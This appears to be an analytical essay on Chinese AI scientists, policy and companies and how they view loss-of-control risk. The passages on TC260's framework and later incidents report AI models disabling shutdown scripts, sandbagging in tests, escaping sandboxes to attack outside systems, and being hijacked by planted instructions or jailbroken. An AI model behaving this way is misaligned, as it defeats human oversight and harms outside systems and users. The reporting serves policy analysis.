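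Three weeks later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provided the best direct evidence of covert Chinese activity. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and posed as Americans. The users produced posts and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and often attached links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. Because OpenAI depends on data centres, it had an incentive to make the campaign sound effective, so its finding that the campaign spread very little is especially credible.

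Later investigators found more activity but no clear effect. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported on about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm and noted that opposition was already widespread. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, collected examples of Chinese, Russian and Iranian posts against data centres. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly all of these posts translated or reposted work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

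Americans have turned against data centres. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) reports that voters in an August 2025 poll were evenly split on having one built nearby, and that 71% were opposed by the following May. A few hundred accounts with hardly any readers cannot explain a change of that size, but electricity prices and local disputes might. The investor Kevin O'Leary claimed "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of a protest against his Utah project were Chinese proxies. According to Richards, O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

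The allegation has persisted despite weak evidence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, cited OpenAI's findings as a sign that China wants to hold back America's AI industry. FDD (2026) also reported that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Brett Guthrie had asked for federal investigations. On 3 December, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to look into Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*). Investigators with access to bank records could find evidence that journalists have missed.

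Even proof of a large campaign would reveal little about the scientists. The covert posts that OpenAI found were about electricity bills, not self-replicating or deceptive AI, and could have been written without Yao's or Bengio's warnings. Chinese propagandists could exploit a scientist's fear without having caused it, just as they exploit real anger about power prices. The allegation is much more relevant to whether Beijing is showing restraint. A government that subsidises its own data centres while its media attack America's is competing hard, and Lyman has better evidence for that part of his case than for his case against Zeng and Xue.

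## Whether the signatories mean it and how many Chinese scientists agree

Several senior Chinese AI scientists have given warnings in Chinese that are similar to the joint statements, in speeches to Chinese audiences or on Chinese websites, and nobody promoted them abroad. This suggests that the joint statements are not just a performance for foreigners, since few foreigners would see these other warnings.

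This argument comes from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. *Introducing Logogram* identifies the writer only as Karson, an American who has studied Chinese language, culture and history for 16 years and has lived in San Francisco, Shanghai, Washington and Taipei. He is very probably Karson Elmgren, who wrote the history of CnAISDA with Singer and Guest. AI Frontiers' short biography, *Karson Elmgren*, is consistent with this, listing work with OpenAI, RAND and a Georgetown University research centre. If so, the essay adds new evidence but not an independent opinion, since he, Singer and their colleagues had already concluded that the scientists were sincere.

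Karson was answering people who assume that China has no debate about AI risk. One of them, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". A Chinese speech to a Chinese audience refutes that, whether or not the speaker meant it.

Karson argues that the speeches would have been badly planned as propaganda for foreigners, because their main effect has been on Chinese opinion. People in China who follow AI casually will have heard few more authoritative views on where it is heading. A government that wanted only to race ahead on AI would gain nothing by making its own citizens nervous about the technology.

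The argument rules out a foreign audience, but the scientists could have other motives. Karson thinks some Chinese experts may talk about safety largely to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and he is most suspicious of those whose interest is recent and shallow. He adds that prominent figures sometimes repeat messages officials have given them, and that sensible people avoid contradicting the Party. But scientists have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not settled its view, so their statements there are some evidence of what they think. An early, detailed warning that came before official policy is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than a recent, vague one that followed it.

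### Huang, Zhou and Zhang

Karson picked these three because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety and Western media have covered them less than others. They are not a sample of the IDAIS signatories. Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, while Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory.

Huang, a professor at Peking University who chairs BAAI, has the longest record. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one and thought it might be able to improve itself repeatedly. He hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, but admitted he did not know whether people would meet "angels or devils". The article appeared two years before China's national AI plan and eight years before the first IDAIS meeting, so he can't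 have been following either.

Huang's views on what to do about the danger are less clear. In mid-2025 he credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5, which Karson calls implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview Huang said the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also said people should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in their passion for development, though he doubted they would. According to Logogram, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

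The gap between Huang's words and his institute's work casts more doubt on his urgency than on his sincerity. Since 2015, he has consistently forecast human-level AI for around 2045, so he could believe in the danger without seeing it as urgent.

Zhou's record is almost the reverse. He says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he only recently began speaking publicly about safety. His well-known "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance together, so that a graph of one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI systems, published a similar graph, and Karson suspects he borrowed the idea. Yet the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs, has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Judged by effort,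 Zhou has the strongest case for sincerity of the three.

Karson is harder on the content of Zhou's ideas. Zhou's "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" sorts safety techniques into three layers:

- Approximate alignment: training that makes a system behave roughly as people want.
- Intervention: methods that let people inspect and correct the system more precisely.
- Reflection: methods by which a system examines its own actions and improves its understanding of human values.

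Karson found some of the sorting arbitrary, because closely related training methods end up in different layers. Several entries, such as "scalable oversight", are research goals rather than usable techniques. He had a similar complaint about SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou seems to regard as an example of designing for safety from the start. Its developers trained it in much the same way as other leading models. These are good reasons to doubt that the Shanghai laboratory has solved anything, but they don't show that the plan's author is only pretending to worry.

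Translated quotations can easily mislead. Zhang Bo, who helped to found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, told an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks already are to control, which a Western reader could mistake for the loss of control that the IDAIS signatories fear. The dangers he stressed at the time were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

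He has also warned about superintelligence, saying that AI could have "catastrophic consequences" if it developed "subjective consciousness". Karson thinks he meant something like long-term goals, strategic planning and awareness of its own situation. Zhang also believes that people cannot make an intelligent machine obey them completely, because intelligence requires "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells technology for protecting AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks.

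Karson's general complaint is that the three men's views seem "not fully thought-through", as if nobody had argued with them hard enough. Some of their ideas also resemble earlier Western ones. A borrowed belief can still be sincere, but Chinese and Western scientists did not all reach the same conclusion separately, so their agreement counts for less than independent agreement would.

### How far the concern spreads

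The views of three outspoken people aren't enough to establish what most Chinese AI researchers think. Nor are the lists of signatories, which leave out anyone who declined to sign or wasn't invited. The best measure would be a survey of a random sample of researchers.

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) gives the impression that there are hardly any. It cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The article attributes this optimism to useful everyday products, government promotion, and a generation's experience of technology making life better. But KPMG surveyed the general public, and the article quotes no AI scientists. The people it quotes include a film director, a game developer, a business school professor and a technology writer. The article shows that Chinese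 consumers are optimistic, but it provides very little evidence about the views of the people who build the systems.

The article also suggests a reason worried people might be hard to find. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers who fear for their jobs to the Luddites. China does not allow independent labour unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. A scientist could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safer. The pressure to keep quiet is probably weaker on loss of control than on unemployment, since Xi himself has said that AI must not "spiral out of control".

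Chinese researchers have had every chance to hear the Western arguments about AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays, including "AI 2027" and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The Chinese summaries were generally credible and conveyed the urgency of the originals, though they often avoided the rivalry with America and the question of Party control. Researchers who dismiss the danger have therefore probably heard the case for it, and it is harder to tell whether those who repeat the case believe it or are just familiar with it.

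Publications are a better guide to what researchers work on. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, or about 90 in all. Some tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", which are close to the concerns in the Beijing red lines. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of the papers. According to Tse's later figure, output had more than doubled within a year, but a few busy laboratories could account for much of that growth. Researchers may also study deceptive models out of interest, without expecting a catastrophe.

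In a rough check using Georgetown University's map of scientific papers, a reader of the Logogram essay found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth of the total. The ones he listed were mainly about making models resist manipulation, explaining their decisions, and training them to avoid unsafe actions. Most of that work would be worth doing even if nobody feared losing control of AI.

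Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes what may be a more typical official view. It summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its analysts seem to agree with the signatories about what could go wrong but disagree about how soon it could happen.

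A similar gap may exist inside companies. One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI developers are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people but not of AI that far surpasses them. If so, that would explain why people who accept much of the technical argument are not more alarmed.

Tang Jie, who signed the Venice statement, also co-founded the AI developer Zhipu. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them, as a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes other Chinese developers trying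 to catch up with Anthropic on the same technology.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines. Whether the new model would cross the red line on self-improvement depends on how much of the work Zhipu's engineers do themselves. American companies also warn about self-improving AI while building it, so Tang's position isn't necessarily hypocritical. But it shows that a signatory can describe a danger accurately and still regard the technology behind it as the way forward.

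Concern about advanced AI therefore seems to be respectable among senior Chinese scientists, and a growing minority work on the risks. Far fewer seem to think the worst dangers are close, and support for a slowdown depends more on that belief than on general concern.

### Gao Wen and "Development is paramount"

"Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Huang wrote with six colleagues, appears to be the 2021 paper in which Gao Wen warned that self-improving AGI would by default bring catastrophe. If so, two of the most senior figures in Chinese AI co-wrote it.

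The paper traces the risk to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Western researchers had drawn up similar lists. Karson thought the rest of the paper confused. It treats "consciousness" as something to build in one place and as a danger in another. It calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to giving machines human values, but soon afterwards says that recreating those values this way would be extremely difficult. The paper's warning is clear, but its authors had not worked out how to address the risk.

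Five years later, Gao spoke on a panel at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Two days before the panel, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published essays saying their companies had slowed some of their own work. The South China Morning Post reported the panel on 3 December, and two other outlets relayed its account. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao as saying, "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) includes the next sentence, in which Gao opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

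But Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, saying these should be restricted. Such systems are very close to what he and his colleagues warned about in 2021.

Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and asked Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel and signed three of the IDAIS statements, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

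Xinhua's Chinese report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), does not mention Gao, so its readers could easily have missed the argument about a slowdown. It leads with Harry Shum, who chairs the university's council, saying that AI had moved from what it "can do" to what it "should do" and that general principles now needed clear laws and practical standards. A government that used scientists' caution only to influence foreigners would more likely have emphasized development in its domestic coverage and kept talk of rules for audiences abroad. One news report is weak evidence, though, and the Hong Kong audience was international.

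Gao's two positions are consistent. In 2021 he described what would happen if a particular kind of system improved itself without safeguards. In 2026 he opposed restricting AI in general but accepted restrictions on systems of roughly that kind. He had also said in 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility, which would make a general slowdown seem even less necessary to him.

But his position works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in time to stop it, and Xue cast doubt on that. If a company learns only after training a model that it can rewrite its goals, a rule that applies only to such models takes effect too late. Slowing all of the most advanced AI development would then be one of the few ways to leave time for testing. The disagreement between Gao and Amodei is therefore partly about how good the tests are, and researchers in both countries could help to settle it.

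Gao may also have been less free to speak than he was in 2021. By December 2026 Beijing had rejected the American calls to slow down, as Rao reported in September, and Gao sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, so he could hardly have endorsed a slowdown in public. By Karson's reasoning about when Chinese experts speak freely, "Development is paramount" reveals little about Gao's private views. His exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is more informative, because he could have left it out.

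A scientist could sign the Beijing red lines and still agree with everything Gao said in Hong Kong, because the red lines forbid only certain systems. They do not call for a general slowdown, so signing them is not evidence that a scientist supports one. Even the call to prohibit superintelligence, which Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed, would let companies keep developing any AI short of superintelligence.

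## What China's government and companies have done

The scientists who signed the Beijing and Venice statements asked governments to register the most powerful AI models, have outsiders check them and stop any that would cross a red line. Chinese officials have since adopted much of the scientists' language. By September 2026, an official committee was warning about AI that improves itself and models that deceive their testers. But the government has made few rules that would hold back a company's most powerful model over the risk that people might lose control of it.

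### Official words and what they require

| Text | What it contains on control | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain under human control | Nothing binding. Developers should make AI easier to explain and predict |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing binding. Governments promise to keep cooperating |
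| Party plenum decision, July 2024 | No specific danger | State bodies must set up AI safety oversight |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's misbehaviour |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI should "always remain under human control" | Authorities should pay close attention to the risks |
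| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improving AI, and models that deceive testers | Nothing binding. Regulators gain a yardstick |

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It includes a principle of human control alongside complaints about "exclusive groups" of countries and about states that use technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese officials have discussed human control and these complaints together ever since.

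The plenum decision carries more authority, because ministries have to act on what the Party leadership decides. Sheehan inferred from the placement of the sentence on AI safety that the leadership meant large-scale dangers. But the sentence calls for stronger cybersecurity institutions as well as AI safety oversight, so a ministry could carry out the order by dealing with hackers. More than two years later, China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

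The clearest change in official thinking is in the safety framework of TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, the CAC. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. In the first, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that gained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two Carnegie researchers, reports that Chinese plans for technical standards also show growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

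TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer places the danger entirely in the future. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will outpace people's ability to predict and control it.

They also described misbehaviour that the industry has already reported. A model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. It may get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The drafters gave three examples:

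- Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real outside systems to raise their scores.

The drafters did not name any company, but the last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

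The framework covers most of the Beijing red lines, including self-improvement, unauthorised power, autonomous cyberattacks and deception. TC260 classifies these as risks for people to manage, whereas the signatories wanted to prohibit them. On catastrophic risk, the framework's stated principle is to "actively study" norms that countries could agree on. The signatories had proposed such norms two and a half years earlier.

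TC260's priorities also differ from theirs. The drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that makes preventing risk their starting point. They also list export controls and technological monopoly as safety risks, because these can cut off China's supply of chips and software. Deceptive models and American chip controls therefore appear in the same chapter on the inherent risks of AI, and the word *anquan* covers both. An American negotiator who proposes talks on "AI safety" should expect the Chinese side to regard chips as part of the subject.

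In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the framework is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. He thought companies would also follow it to win their customers' trust. Companies had some say in its content, since 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists businesses and research institutes among those that helped TC260 write it.

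Xi's Shanghai speech added little to the principle he had introduced in 2023, but he did tell the authorities to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI. According to Wen, TC260 had already sorted risks into inherent and derivative ones in its 2025 framework. Xi therefore seems to have adopted technical categories from a standards committee, and scientists such as Zhou Bowen now have this kind of route into policy. The categories are broad enough to include job losses, however, so Xi's use of them doesn't show that he shares the scientists' worst fears.

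### Where the binding rules apply

China already has something like the registration system that the IDAIS scientists requested in Beijing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. But the scientists wanted registration to depend on a model's computing power or capability, while the Chinese rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory would therefore not have to file a model that it used only in-house, even if the model could improve its own successor.

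The guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026, come closer to the scientists' concerns because they address control of AI systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking travel or writing and running software. Developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. But the duty to improve sets no minimum standard and does not require anyone to delay a release.

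The courts may give companies a stronger incentive to keep their AI agents under control. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who is liable when AI causes harm. Providers of generative AI that exists only as software are liable only if they are at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe. The standard for robots is harsher. The risk of having to pay compensation gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is poor protection against a catastrophe, because the courts might not survive to award compensation.

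In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy and society, with a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and other new AI products by 2027. No Chinese safety document contains a comparable numerical target. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The rules fit that description well, and so does the adoption target, which officials would be unlikely to set if they doubted they could govern the technology.

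### What companies promised

Zhipu made the most demanding promise of any Chinese company. In May 2024 it was the only mainland Chinese firm among the sixteen companies that announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

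In that last clause, Zhipu promises restraint. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after Seoul, but they do not include Zhipu or the French developer Mistral, which had also signed the Seoul commitments. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what would make Zhipu stop, so its promise has no practical content yet.

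Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, made the broader promise of December 2024 that the China Media Project later tested. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their own models misbehave before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models could do, and support research on the safety of the most advanced AI. They set no risk thresholds and did not promise to halt the development or release of any model.

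The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) is the state institute that runs the industry alliance behind this pledge. A year later, it reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences against AI risks were still at an exploratory stage, that testing was becoming harder and that the industry urgently needed an overall framework for action. This is a candid assessment from a body with good reason to present the pledge as a success. It suggests that many companies were still working out how to do what they had promised.

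### What the tests found

State-backed laboratories have published more about dangerous abilities than most Chinese companies have. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, released a framework that sets a "yellow line" as an early warning before each red line. The laboratory's researchers then tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework and found none over a red line. Some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The yellow lines are close to what the Venice signatories meant by early-warning thresholds, although the laboratory cannot block anyone else's release.

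DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in September 2025, with its *Nature* article on the model. Its researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. They said a separate filter, which screens requests and answers, made R1 much safer. Anyone who downloads the open model can run it without the filter.

The worst result for a Chinese company came later that month, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. In one test, called agent hijacking, testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted hostile instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation,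 hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is not a neutral judge, because the commerce secretary used its findings to warn people against relying on foreign AI. But the China Media Project found similarly weak safeguards in DeepSeek and Alibaba models with a simpler test, which makes CAISI's result more credible. That result is good evidence that DeepSeek had put less effort into safeguards than its American rivals by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a hijacked agent does what a human attacker wants, whereas the IDAIS scientists mostly fear systems that resist everybody's instructions. The three models are also more than a year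 old.

By 2026 developers in both countries had models that escaped their test environments. The Straits Times reports that in August, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the isolation of a test at Britain's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu that anyone can download, because more tightly restricted American models were less helpful with the forensics. Loosely restricted models can help defenders as well as attackers, so comparing refusal rates doesn't show which country's models are safer overall.

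Voluntary promises cover only part of the industry. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. She argues that both countries should slow the race and that their companies and researchers should have direct channels for sharing safety information. Such channels would be most useful for incidents like the one involving Kimi K3, because a flaw in one laboratory's test environment may well exist in another's.

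### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, American AI leaders called for slower AI development, which is close to what the scientists' statements imply. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for it on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay over the weekend. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

The same essay contained a plan to hold China back. Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his expectation that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei combined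 the restrictions with a slowdown because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. But for a Chinese official, the proposal meant joining a slowdown that would leave China further behind. If America wants Chinese cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

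Reports differ about which ministry answered Amodei. Stan attributes the reply to the commerce ministry, which accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xinhua and Castillo and Chan attribute it to Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman. Castillo and Chan report that the commerce ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American agencies, which had accused Chinese developers a few days before the essay of "distilling" American models (training a model on another model's output to copy its abilities). The commerce ministry rejected that charge and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Stan probably confused this statement with the Foreign Ministry's reply, which concerns the slowdown.

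Guo's reply is best known in English for the word "fear-mongering". 第一财经's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) quotes his Chinese words, which are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The reporter had asked him about American AI companies that called China's AI a threat to the United States, so Guo was mainly objecting to the claim that China is dangerous. Western readers who saw only the English could easily conclude that Beijing had mocked the idea of AI risk itself.

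Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify, and Guo's answer appeared the next day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He said that AI was developing "at an incredible speed", so it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited the new TC260 framework as an example of what China was doing. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports his view that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main forum. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and he did not mention biological weapons, which Bloomberg had also asked about.

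State media were much blunter. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The paper's news pages quoted Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, who said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company gains in value and political importance when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation, but he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Critics in this coverage questioned Amodei's motives far more often than they argued that the danger was imaginary.

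Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks, which appeared on the Sunday of the same weekend, shows what worries the security services more than Guo's diplomatic language does. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out all six of his risks:

1. Hostile forces could use fabricated video and automated accounts to attack China's political system.
2. AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.
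3. Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use their lead in AI, and controls on exports, to hold others back.
5. Biased or opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions could disrupt society, and the law is falling behind.
6. AI is changing warfare.

None of the six items on Chen's list is loss of control. Four are mainly about foreigners or hostile forces using AI against China, and Chen told readers to seize AI's opportunities as well as guard against its risks. His job as minister of state security gives him reason to focus on foreign enemies, so his list doesn't represent the whole government. Loss of control is much more prominent in TC260's framework, which came out a day later. But Chen is much closer to the top of the Party than a standards committee is, and his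 essay is a reason not to assume that the committee's language reflects the leadership's main concern.

In contrast to Amodei, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in Shanghai that Chinese developers might have to go faster until they "could also feel the risks" (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). He suggested that because American companies had far more computing power, they might see dangers that Chinese companies could not. He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. On the day his remarks were reported, the American congressman Ro Khanna was asking Chinese laboratories to help slow the pace.

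Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from more training, which is one reason to discount Xu's advice. His premise has better support, since Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If so, part of the difference between American and Chinese attitudes comes from experience, and Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow, because Chinese developers could learn about the dangers from American test results without reproducing them. Kimi K3 had also escaped from its British test environment a month earlier, so some of the evidence already came from a Chinese model.

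Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who specialises in making AI software run efficiently, wrote in a widely read blog post that AI would probably match his own work within six months to a year. He saw no point in holding back, because other companies' models would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in Zhang's translation (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Liu also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. Some Americans make the same argument when they say they cannot slow down because of China.

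The US government also rejected the idea. President Trump said on the Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he called efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

### What Beijing's answer is evidence of

The episode is evidence that China would not accept a slowdown on Amodei's terms. It is much weaker evidence about other terms, because nobody with authority offered any. Amodei runs a company and could not promise that America would slow down, and the president, who could have promised it, refused. The stronger version of step 3, that China would not slow down even if America did so under terms both could verify, is therefore untested.

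The chip controls weaken the test further, since a Chinese government willing to accept a fair deal would probably have rejected this one too. In the first section's invented example, the reader had 13% confidence in Chinese restraint after the scientists signed. If a government willing to restrain itself would still reject Amodei's package 85% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time, Beijing's rejection lowers that confidence only to about 12%.

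China's response to a formal American offer of a mutual, verified slowdown without new chip controls would be far more informative. If a willing government would reject such an offer 30% of the time and an unwilling one would still reject it 95% of the time, a rejection would reduce the probability that the government is willing from the same 13% to below 5%, and an acceptance would raise it to about 68%.

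Guo's second answer is further evidence against the theory that Chinese statements about AI safety are meant to slow America down. Bloomberg asked him about the calls for a slowdown without repeating Amodei's attack on China, and he still did not encourage them. The theory could be true only if Beijing wants America alone to slow down but avoids saying so for fear of being asked to do the same. That is possible, but if Beijing passes up its best opportunities to encourage a slowdown, it is hard to tell whether it is trying to encourage one at all.

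Later evidence is mixed. The Party journal published a warning in November, but Gao Wen defended development in December. Sheehan and Zhuang found a similar mix of interest and doubt among Chinese policy experts.

### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials began negotiating about AI before the dispute, and their talks give some idea of what each side will accept. Their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without an agreement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that the two governments have endorsed. Neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing, and they set up no way to verify compliance.

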